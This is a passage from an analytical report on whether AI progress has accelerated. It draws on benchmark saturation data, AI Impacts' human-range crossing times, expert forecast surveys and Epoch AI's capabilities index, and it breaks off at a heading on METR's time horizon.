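Real records have the same problem. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores. The number of benchmarks in their data began to rise in 2013 and rose faster in 2017 and 2018. To check how complete the website was, they read 365 papers that cited a sample of datasets, found 14 with record scores, and estimated that the website held about a third of all record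 results. Because they found only 14 such papers, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. They also cite evidence that the website favoured recent work, so a count of its records partly measures how thoroughly people filled it in.

The same data show the growth stalling in 2020, most clearly for language. But OpenAI published GPT-3 that year, and most people would now consider 2020 an important year for language models.

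Counting announcements of new records works no better. Oh found that often more than 30% of papers at major AI conferences claim a state-of-the-art result in their abstracts, while the number of papers has grown rapidly. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between leading systems failed at least one of his three simple checks. The number of announced records can therefore rise because there are more papers, even if systems are not improving any faster.

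The remedy is to choose the list of tasks before looking at the dates, along with the pass mark for each task and how finely to divide it. Gary Marcus's five tasks for 2029 are a small example, and researchers' forecasts of milestones supply longer ones. But a fixed list is biased too, because machines tend to do the easier tasks first, so arrivals slow down as the list runs out. The list also can't include tasks that nobody had thought of. A fair comparison of the 1990s with the 2020s would need a list for each decade, drawn up by the same rules from the problems that researchers considered open at the start of that decade.

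### How long benchmarks last

Another approach is to measure how long each benchmark lasted, from its launch until machines reached the human baseline or saturated the test. This avoids arguments about what counts as AI. Many people believe these lifetimes have shrunk, and Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, treats the rapid replacement of benchmarks as an indirect sign that AI's capabilities are accelerating.

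Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues made an influential version of the claim in *Dynabench* (2021). They wrote that machines once took decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark and now routinely did so within a few years. Their best example was GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks from 2018. Its creators had thought it was beyond the methods of the time, but it was saturated within a year. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper about the same project, contrasts three older benchmarks that took "several years" to saturate (handwritten digits, Switchboard and ImageNet) with three newer language benchmarks that took about a year.

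These comparisons rest on a few famous tests and loose dates. *Dynatask* dates Switchboard from 1992, and Microsoft first claimed human parity on it in 2016, a gap of 24 years rather than several. The chart in *Dynabench* doesn't show how far behind people the first systems were. Kiela and colleagues drew every benchmark's line from −1, for the first result, to 0, for human performance, so a test on which the first system was five points behind people looks as hard as one on which it was fifty points behind. A short line may only mean that the first system was already close to human performance.

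Kiela and colleagues also did not think that the machines had mastered the abilities being tested. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best models got over 90% right on the two standard tests but no more than 50% on examples that people had written specifically to fool such models. How close the models seemed to mastering this task therefore depended on the test used.

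Ott and colleagues looked at many more benchmarks. They sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape and found that 43% rose more or less continuously, 35% levelled off early and 22% stayed flat for a while and then jumped. They concluded that many benchmarks, especially recent ones, approach saturation quickly. But they measured levelling off against the best score anyone had recorded, so an abandoned benchmark would look much like a solved one. Abandonment was common, since about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates.

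The newest systematic study gives little support to the idea that benchmarks are becoming saturated steadily faster. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 43% of language benchmarks less than two years old and in 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, calls it suggestive at most. If benchmarks typically lasted three or four years, far fewer of the young ones and far more of the old ones should be saturated. Some seem to become saturated almost immediately, while others stay useful for years.

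Even this is uncertain, because of how the researchers measured saturation and chose the benchmarks. Their index ignores how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which the leading models all do equally badly can count as highly saturated. Most of the benchmarks also had to appear in at least five of the reports that AI companies published between 2022 and 2025. A test that became saturated in 2019 would probably have disappeared from such reports, so the old tests in the study are likely to be more durable than old tests in general. The study is also a snapshot, so it doesn't show how long each benchmark took to saturate, or what share of young benchmarks were already saturated in 2015.

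Any average of benchmark lifetimes is also biased, and the bias is stronger for more recent benchmarks. In 2026, a benchmark from 2024 has a known lifetime only if it lasted two years or less. One that will last until 2034 is left out of the average. The average lifetime would therefore fall for later launch years even if benchmarks were being saturated no faster than before. A fairer measure is the share of each year's new benchmarks that were saturated within a fixed period, such as two years.

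### The newest tests

Several recent benchmarks started with very low scores and still didn't last long:

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Late 2023 | 39% | 87.7% (December 2024) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | Mostly below 10% | Above 40% (by June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 5% | 77.1% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) |
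| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026, standard harness) |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% not counting mistakes they recognised themselves. The best models started well above the 25% expected from guessing and passed both expert scores in about a year.

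François Chollet's original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, date from 2019 and went unsolved for about five years. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024, but the company's o3 model scored 76% that December. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in early 2026. In Ott and colleagues' terms, this is a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

ARC-AGI-2 lasted much less time. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, with a typical time of about two minutes, and that nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. Google reported a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro eleven months after the benchmark's launch. That is higher than the success rate of human attempts, but lower than the share of puzzles that at least one person solved.

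In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model and keeps track of its work. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with another harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working notes. By that score, machines reached the human level in under six months, but they hadn't reached it with the standard harness, the only one of the two that allows a fair comparison between companies.

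FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% of 50 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

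The two FrontierMath scores are not quite comparable. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes Epoch's corrections to errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. But the errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound ones.

A list of the fastest cases would leave out tasks that AI has been slower to master. By June 2026, more than a year after the launch of Humanity's Last Exam, the best models scored above 40% on its 2,500 questions, which cover many academic subjects. Jedlička notes that this was still below human experts. AI is further behind in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 Stanford report that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

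### Does a shorter life mean faster progress?

How long a benchmark lasts depends on two things:

lifetime = distance from the starting level to the target ÷ pace of progress

Suppose AI's capability rises by a steady 10 units a year. A test that starts 100 units out of reach lasts ten years, one that starts 30 units out lasts three, and one that starts 10 units out lasts one. If researchers launched the tests in that order, a reader who saw only how long each one lasted would wrongly conclude that progress had sped up tenfold.

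Test designers have some control over how much room a test leaves for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises them to make tests hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, because a test on which the top model already scores 80% leaves hardly any. It also cites advice from Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold.

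A low score at launch doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last long, however. In a typical benchmark, models master the easy questions first, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how fewer and fewer of the remaining questions then separate good models from better ones. The score climbs slowly if the questions range from easy to very hard, but stays near zero and then rises quickly if they are all about equally hard. We can estimate the size of this effect with Ho and colleagues' formula for the S-curve. Going from 5% to 97.6% takes about 6.6 units of capability when the steepness α is 1, but only 2.2 when it is 3. At one unit a year, the first test would last almost seven years and the second just over two.

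Developers may also work towards a particular test. A company that publishes its score on a benchmark with every release has a reason to train for it, and scores can then rise faster than the underlying ability. Akhtar and colleagues found little statistical evidence for this. After they adjusted for a benchmark's age, saturation was not significantly related to how often researchers cited it, and had almost no relation to how often companies' reports mentioned it. But companies already used most of the benchmarks in their sample, so it may have included too few neglected ones to show a difference.

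Test questions can leak into training data too, and a model that remembers an answer doesn't need to work it out. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on its fix. Scores rose by 67 percentage points in one year, according to figures that Margondai and colleagues cite. They also cite a study in which models had to name the faulty file from the bug report alone. The models succeeded far more often on projects in SWE-bench than on others, which suggests that they remembered the code.

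SWE-bench also has flaws that make scores too low. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that programmers had checked. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that repaired every bug properly could therefore score as low as 84%, and one that scored much higher might have done so partly because it had learned what the tests require.

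Memorised answers help models reach the benchmark's ceiling sooner, while faulty tests hold good models' scores below it. Nobody knows how long SWE-bench Verified would have lasted without these flaws, so the rapid rise in its scores is poor evidence about the pace of progress. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

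Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, even though keeping questions secret should help with leaks. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence either way. Contests with new questions every year are more convincing, because the answers can't be memorised beforehand. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems worked for days. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, and the organisers certified the result. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the time limit for human contestants.

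Designers also tend to choose tasks that seem within reach and that software can mark easily. A program can check a number or run code, but checking whether a robot has cleaned a kitchen requires a real kitchen and a person to inspect it. Benchmarks therefore cluster in the areas where AI companies can train and test most easily, and these areas may also progress fastest. It is harder to say whether designers misjudge what is within reach, but GLUE proved much easier than its creators expected.

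These objections apply less to the recent ARC and FrontierMath results than to GLUE. Scores at launch were close to zero, the organisers kept questions private, and outside bodies ran or published the tests. The results make it likely that general-purpose models improved unusually fast in 2025 and 2026 on problems with answers that a computer can check. They are weaker evidence that the pace rose from one benchmark to the next, because nobody knows whether ARC-AGI-3 was as far beyond the models of 2026 as ARC-AGI-1 was beyond those of 2019. Telling whether models improved faster or started closer to solving the newer benchmark requires a shared scale, such as Ho and colleagues'.

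### From beginner to champion

Benchmark lifetimes start when a test is published, a fairly arbitrary date. For several tasks, the research group AI Impacts used a more meaningful measure, the time to cross the human range, which runs from when machines first performed like human beginners to when they matched the best people.

The longest crossing of the human performance range was in chess, at 49 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) counts from 1957, when a program played at about 800 Elo points, to 2006, when the program Rybka's rating passed the highest that any human had then reached. The 800 figure is doubtful because AI Impacts couldn't find out where its source got it. Counting only to Deep Blue's victory in 1997 gives 40 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the crossing in Go at more than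 30 years, because programs could already beat beginners by 1987 and reached the top of the human range in 2017.

| Task | Enters the human range | Reaches the top | Years taken | Most years possible by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | 64 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 63 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | More than 33 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996 | 2016 | 20 | 24 |
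| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 20 | 22 |
| Image labelling | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | 8 |

Later crossings in the table were much shorter, but for Go, StarCraft and eye disease this may come entirely from how AI Impacts chose its cases. The group compiled most of these histories in 2020 and included only tasks that machines had more or less finished, so a task that machines entered in 1998 could appear only if they crossed it in 22 years or less. This limit, shown for every task in the last column, also falls steadily. Go, StarCraft and eye disease all took most of the time available to them, and only image labelling finished far ahead of its limit. The steady decline also disappears when the tasks are sorted by the year machines reached the top, because the crossings then take 38, 49, 3, 20, more than 30 and 20 years.

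The "human range" also differs from task to task. In draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* ends the range in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Chinook had not beaten him in that match when he withdrew because of illness. For the computer game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) had to rely on private conversations for the starting date. The endpoint is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, though not the best in the world, at the game's sequel.

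The range for eye disease is narrower still. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson compared programs with ophthalmologists at finding diabetic damage at the back of the eye. The first program, in 1996, detected 88% of cases, more than the specialists' average of 82%, but it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with their 95%. It therefore started just below expert level, well above a beginner. Johnson says that reaching expert level took about ten years, but the dates on the page, 1996 and late 2016, make it twenty. StarCraft programs took as long to get from novice to professional, which is a wider range.

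The estimate that AI took three years to cross the human range in image labelling depends on how five beginners scored. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task without training and labelled between 74% and 89% of the photographs correctly. AI Impacts took the middle score, 81%, as the beginner's level, which AlexNet passed in 2012. Using the lowest score would lengthen the crossing to four years, because the contest's 2011 winner just passed it. Using the highest would shorten the crossing to one year, because no winner passed that score until 2014.

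The top of the image-labelling range is also low, because it is one practised person's score, whereas the top of the chess range belongs to people who have studied the game since childhood. At the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues measured, chess programs would have taken about 19 years to go from an average player's 1,500 points to a professional's 2,200. Image labelling was still faster, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 3 and 49 years.

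Most of the years spent on image labelling also came before the crossing began. AI Impacts counts at least 14 years between the first successful systems and beginner level, so it took at least 17 years to reach the end of the crossing. Counted from the first program, draughts took 43 years and Go took 49. Image labelling was about three times as fast on this measure, compared with more than ten times as fast for the crossing alone.

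More recent crossings look very quick. Margondai and colleagues conclude that since 2023, where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or beating it in one or two years. They give extra weight to results that outsiders have checked, such as the Olympiad medal, because most of the others are companies' reports on their own products. But the selection problem is even stronger here than in the table, because a crossing that began in 2023 and finished by mid-2026 can't have taken more than about three and a half years. The starting dates also differ. The GPQA crossing is timed from the publication of the questions, when language models had already been learning science from their training text for years.

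A fairer comparison would count every task where machines entered the human range in a given period, including those where they haven't yet crossed it, and calculate the share where they crossed it within five years. In AI Impacts' table, machines did so in none of the five tasks where they entered the range before 2000, and in the only one where they entered it later. For the 2020s, the comparison would have to include household robots as well as science questions, and for most of those tasks five years haven't yet passed.

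## Did researchers notice a speed-up, and were their forecasts right?

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, began asking people who had worked in an AI subfield for twenty years about its progress. They could compare its past and present even without a long-running benchmark. He asked how far the subfield had come in those twenty years, as a share of the distance from where it had started to human-level ability, and whether progress was speeding up (*AI Progress Estimate*, 2012). He told them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because defining it afterwards around its successes would make its progress look greater.

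He asked about fifteen people over five years, mostly at conferences. The table gives most of their answers. The last column shows when each field would reach human level if it kept covering the same share of the distance every twenty years.

| Asked | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Probability methods (several people) | 5–10% | No change | 2192–2392 |
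| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | No change | 2392 |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | No change | 2192 |
| 2013 | Language processing | 20% | – | 2093 |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| 2014 | Early vision | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 2395 |
| 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 2196 |
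| 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 2396 |
| 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – | After 5990 |

Two specialists in constraint satisfaction said their programs had already passed human level twenty years earlier. The expert on constraint reasoning who answered 10% was presumably thinking of a wider problem, such as working out what the constraints are.

The full table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists four people who saw acceleration, two who saw a slowdown and three who saw no change. The page's summary mentions only one who saw acceleration, which was probably correct when it was first published in December 2014. By then, one of five people had reported acceleration, and three of the four who answered in 2015 and 2016 did. One of those three dated the speed-up to the previous two or three years, and the other two to the previous five. Nine answers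 from people Hanson happened to meet are weak evidence, but the speed-up they reported falls in the same years as the one in the ImageNet and Switchboard results.

### From a share to a date

Hanson extrapolated by dividing the years elapsed by the fraction of the distance covered. If a field covers 5% of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 380 remain. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later analyzed all the answers he had collected and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

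Hanson's division works only if equal shares of the distance take equal amounts of time, which depends on the scale. Chess is a good test, because we know how it turned out. On the long-run trend, the best programs rose from about 1,200 rating points in 1957 to 1,950 in 1977, which is 47% of the way to Kasparov's 2,800. At that rate the whole distance takes about 43 years, so programs should have caught up in 2000. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. We could instead measure the same programs by the share of points they would have taken from Kasparov, with half the points as human level. The 1977 program would have taken less than 1% of the points, which puts it about 1.5% of the way to human level, and the same division gives more than 1,300 years. An expert who answers "5%" in conversation doesn't say which kind of scale she means, and she may not know.

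The method also assumes that whatever drove progress over the past twenty years will keep growing as it did. If the computing available to researchers grew a thousandfold in that time, another 372 years at "current rates" would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. Nobody could build that much, and a human brain evidently needs far less. Someone who thinks AI lacks ideas rather than computing can reject this argument, but the number of people looking for ideas has been growing too, so they would still have to explain why progress should continue at the old rate.

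Other forecasts disagreed with Hanson's dates even then. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that researchers asked directly when human-level AI would arrive tended to say in thirty or forty years. She listed several possible reasons for the disagreement. Hanson's sample was small, and people chatting with him may have drifted towards his opinion. People tend to be too optimistic about when their own projects will finish, so the direct answers might be the wrong ones. Researchers might also expect steady exponential growth and not think of that as acceleration.

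A survey in 2016 put Hanson's question to more people, with no Hanson in the room. By AI Impacts' calculation, their answers implied human-level AI 36 years after 2020, a tenth of the time that his answers implied. Much of the difference seems to come from experience, since Hanson had only asked people with twenty years in a field:

| Time in the field | People | Years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
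| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Acceleration would produce this pattern. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in fifteen slow years and 8% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all twenty years would report 10% progress, which extrapolates to 200 years for the whole distance. One who arrived for the last five would report 8%, which extrapolates to about 60 years. The pattern could also arise because newcomers overrate the advances they have seen, and the answers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

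### Hanson's fields in hindsight

Language processing has advanced much faster than extrapolations from researchers' answers in 2013 and 2016, which put human-level performance in 2093 and 2196. Language models have since passed a version of the Turing test and outscored specialists on graduate science questions. They still make things up, so it's debatable whether the field has reached human level, but it's hard to argue that it has covered only another 10% or 20% of the distance.

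Analogical reasoning has no agreed benchmark, but Chollet's original ARC puzzles are a fair substitute. AI has nearly solved them and does less well on the newest set, but both results are far ahead of a schedule that ends in 2392.

The answer on vision is harder to judge. In 2014 Hanson recorded Timothy Meese's estimate of 5%, and a year later networks matched a practised person at labelling photographs. But Meese studies early vision in people, and he may have meant that scientists still understood very little about how it works.

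The low estimates hold up best in robotics. Robots still fail at most real household tasks in 2026, though both of the roboticists Hanson asked said their field was speeding up. Nobody has a good measure for knowledge representation or for explanations people can understand, so there is no way to tell who was right about those.

Hanson's respondents therefore described past progress more accurately than his method predicted later progress. Progress between 1992 and 2012 may well have looked as slow as they said.

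### Faster than three years ago

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of those they asked about the pace of progress, 67% said that it had been faster in the second half of their career and 10% said the first. (A table in the same paper has 65% and 11%.)

The respondents' median career was six years, so half of them were comparing periods of three years or less, roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016 for a typical respondent. Their answers are good evidence that researchers felt a change when neural networks took over, but they can't show whether progress was faster in the 2010s than in the 1980s. According to AI Impacts, most respondents with twenty years' experience also reported acceleration, but there were only eight of them.

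Later rounds repeated the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 56% of respondents in 2022 and 60% in 2023 saw faster progress in the second half of their careers, against 18% and 17% for the first half. They take this as a sign that progress has accelerated. Part of the result may be bias, because people remember recent advances better and understand more of their field late in a career than as students. A majority might therefore report a speed-up every time, even in a field that moved at a constant pace. But this bias can't be overwhelming, since most of the people who answered Hanson's question about pace saw no change or a slowdown.

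### Thirty-two forecasts

Experts in the 2016 survey also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, most of them narrow, such as folding laundry, winning at poker or writing a good history essay for a high school class. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared these predictions with what had happened. For each milestone, he used the year by which the experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it, and judges helped him decide which milestones AI had reached.

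| By 2023, according to Alexander's list | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Reached more than a year early | 6 |
| Reached within a year of the forecast | 5 |
| Due by 2023 but not reached | 6 |
| Not yet due | 15 |

He called the experts' accuracy mind-boggling. One of his examples is the history essay, which they expected AI to be able to write in 2023, just when ChatGPT made it easy.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged the list separately and reached a similar result. He counted ten milestones as met by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). The experts scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If all their dates had been 50% further away,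 or a third closer, they would have scored about 0.26. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which abilities would come first.

Both scorers had to make debatable decisions. Levermore changed his mind about two milestones within days, after readers objected, and the corrected Brier score is 0.21. One of the two was beating the best players at StarCraft II. AlphaStar had beaten a strong professional, which is less than the milestone required. Alexander marked two others inconsistently. His first table lists transcribing accented speech in noise as done in 2022 and making a video of a scene from a new angle as done in 2021, but a later table lists neither as done. The later table looks more accurate on speech, because recognisers were still far behind people on noisy interviews in 2022.

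The survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a well-funded laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. People scoring the forecasts can only see what laboratories chose to do and announce. The experts expected machines to master Angry Birds by about 2020, but machines still had not done so in 2023, perhaps because no well-funded laboratory was interested.

The verdict of "just right" also depends on which forecasts one uses. Grace's team asked some people for the year when a milestone would have a 50% chance, and others for its chance within 10, 20 or 50 years. The second wording usually produces later dates. The published paper combines the two, while Alexander's dates seem to come from the first wording alone. By the combined dates, AI was somewhat ahead of schedule. The essay was due in 2026 and came three years early. At least seven of the eleven milestones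 on Alexander's list came more than a year early, and only four were overdue in 2023.

Levermore found faster progress than expected in writing and coding, and slower progress in games and robotics. Mathematics has since moved faster than expected too. In 2016, experts expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050 and to produce publishable theorems routinely in about 2059. AI's Olympiad gold medal in 2025 and its FrontierMath scores in 2026 don't quite meet these milestones, because a gold medallist isn't always among the very best students and the theorem milestone also requires AI to choose what to prove. But 2050 now looks decades too late. The experts also expected a machine to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant in about 2022, but robots do so badly in real homes that this may still be some way off.

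### The experts who missed what had already happened

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had beaten champions in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had done so in 2021. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones. Researchers had expected those five to take from four to ten years.

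Respondents asked about something already done might have thought they had misunderstood the question. That can't explain their answers on the five milestones that ChatGPT later reached, which no system had reached when they answered.

Alexander suggests that forecasters were expressing how hard a task sounds. They give a moderately hard task five to ten years whatever the date, so in 2016 they expected it in the early 2020s, and in 2022 they expected it around 2030. Forecasters who had a date in mind and learned nothing new would have kept that date, while those who only had a number of years in mind would have made it six years later. The predicted date for the typical milestone became three years later. If Alexander is right, the experts of 2016 did well partly because five to ten years happened to be correct.

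The explanation fits the narrow tasks better than the survey's most quoted question, about high-level machine intelligence. The survey defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Here researchers have cut the distance sharply:

| Answers collected | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
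| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The last row comes from a survey round that AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were more than 18 months old by then and predate the Olympiad gold medal. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that only about 10% of the invited researchers had replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

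All these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. In the 2024 results, the date by which machines could do every task is 2042, but the date for every occupation is 2098, and nobody has fully explained the gap. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

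### An earlier date is not a faster pace

The fall from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year shows that researchers were surprised, but not necessarily that they saw progress speed up. Suppose someone expects a score to rise from zero in 2020 by 5 points a year and reach 100 in 2040. It actually rises by 10 points a year, so in 2025 it stands at 50 and she moves her date to 2030. Her date moved even though the score rose at a constant rate. If the pace had instead doubled in 2025, and she had correctly predicted that, her date would have stayed the same despite the acceleration.

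Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the share of researchers who saw faster progress in the second half of their careers rose only from 56% to 60%. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks also changed little, shifting by one year on average, with 21 becoming earlier and 11 later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks with the 2016 survey, and researchers now expected 15 of them later than respondents had then. ChatGPT seems to have changed what researchers thought was possible in the long run much more than what they expected of any particular narrow task.

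Hanson's old question comes closer to measuring pace, because respondents estimate how much progress has been made and how long it took. The answers implied that human-level performance was about 40 years away in 2016 and 19 years away in 2023. After those seven years, a constant rate of progress on a constant scale would have left about 33 years to go. Either progress had sped up or researchers had come to think that less progress was still needed than they had thought before. Many respondents had short careers, which affects both figures.

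The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has started a survey that can follow opinions more closely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results from a panel that includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public for comparison. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes the survey's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The panel's members disagree widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 round gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

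*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a question about progress by 2030. People could choose only slow, moderate or rapid progress, so anyone who expected something else had to pick the nearest option.

In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Progress on benchmarks tends to be ahead of progress on the abilities people care about, so the experts may be less wrong about what AI can do in jobs or laboratories than about test scores. But if the institute is right, the panel's forecast dates will keep getting earlier as results come in, even if the pace of progress doesn't change.

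## Has progress sped up since 2024, and does that reach narrow tasks?

Experts can predict earlier dates even when progress hasn't sped up, so we have to measure progress directly, on a scale that stays useful after models max out any one benchmark. The best-known such scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Both track general-purpose models and show faster progress since 2024.

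### The Epoch index

Epoch AI calculates its index with Ho and colleagues' method, which fits S-curves to benchmark scores to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. In an invented example, model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. If both curves have a steepness of 1, A's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are four units apart. Model B is tested only on the hard benchmark and model C only on the easy one, and both score 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so B is four units more capable than C.

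Scores determine only the differences between models, so researchers have to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero. On their scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch's public index uses larger numbers.

Progress on the index sped up once and then stayed steady. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In later data, which run to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI finds a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

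Epoch AI also tested whether a speed-up describes the data better than a constant pace. It fitted several curves to some of the results and checked how well each predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines predicted these three best.

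Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a speed-up could be detected, using artificial data in which capabilities suddenly began to rise faster while benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. With moderate noise in the scores, they usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Noise affected this delay most, and raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

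When they applied the same procedure to real models, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. That is 1.95 times as steep, just short of the doubling they required for a detection. Because the procedure often raises false alarms, this result would be weak evidence by itself. METR's data support it, but they are only partly independent evidence because both measures follow many of the same models.

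A forum post called *General capability* raises a more basic objection. It compares Epoch's index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If the same gain in capability adds more points near the top of the index than lower down, steady progress will look like a speed-up.

Ho and colleagues offer a partial answer by converting capability into time horizons. Capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so the two measures agree fairly well. By their formula, the slope before April 2024 corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 6.4 months, and the slope afterwards to one that doubles every 3.3 months. The speedup therefore also appears when progress is measured in human working time, though equal ratios of working time may not be equal steps in difficulty either.

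### METR's time horizon

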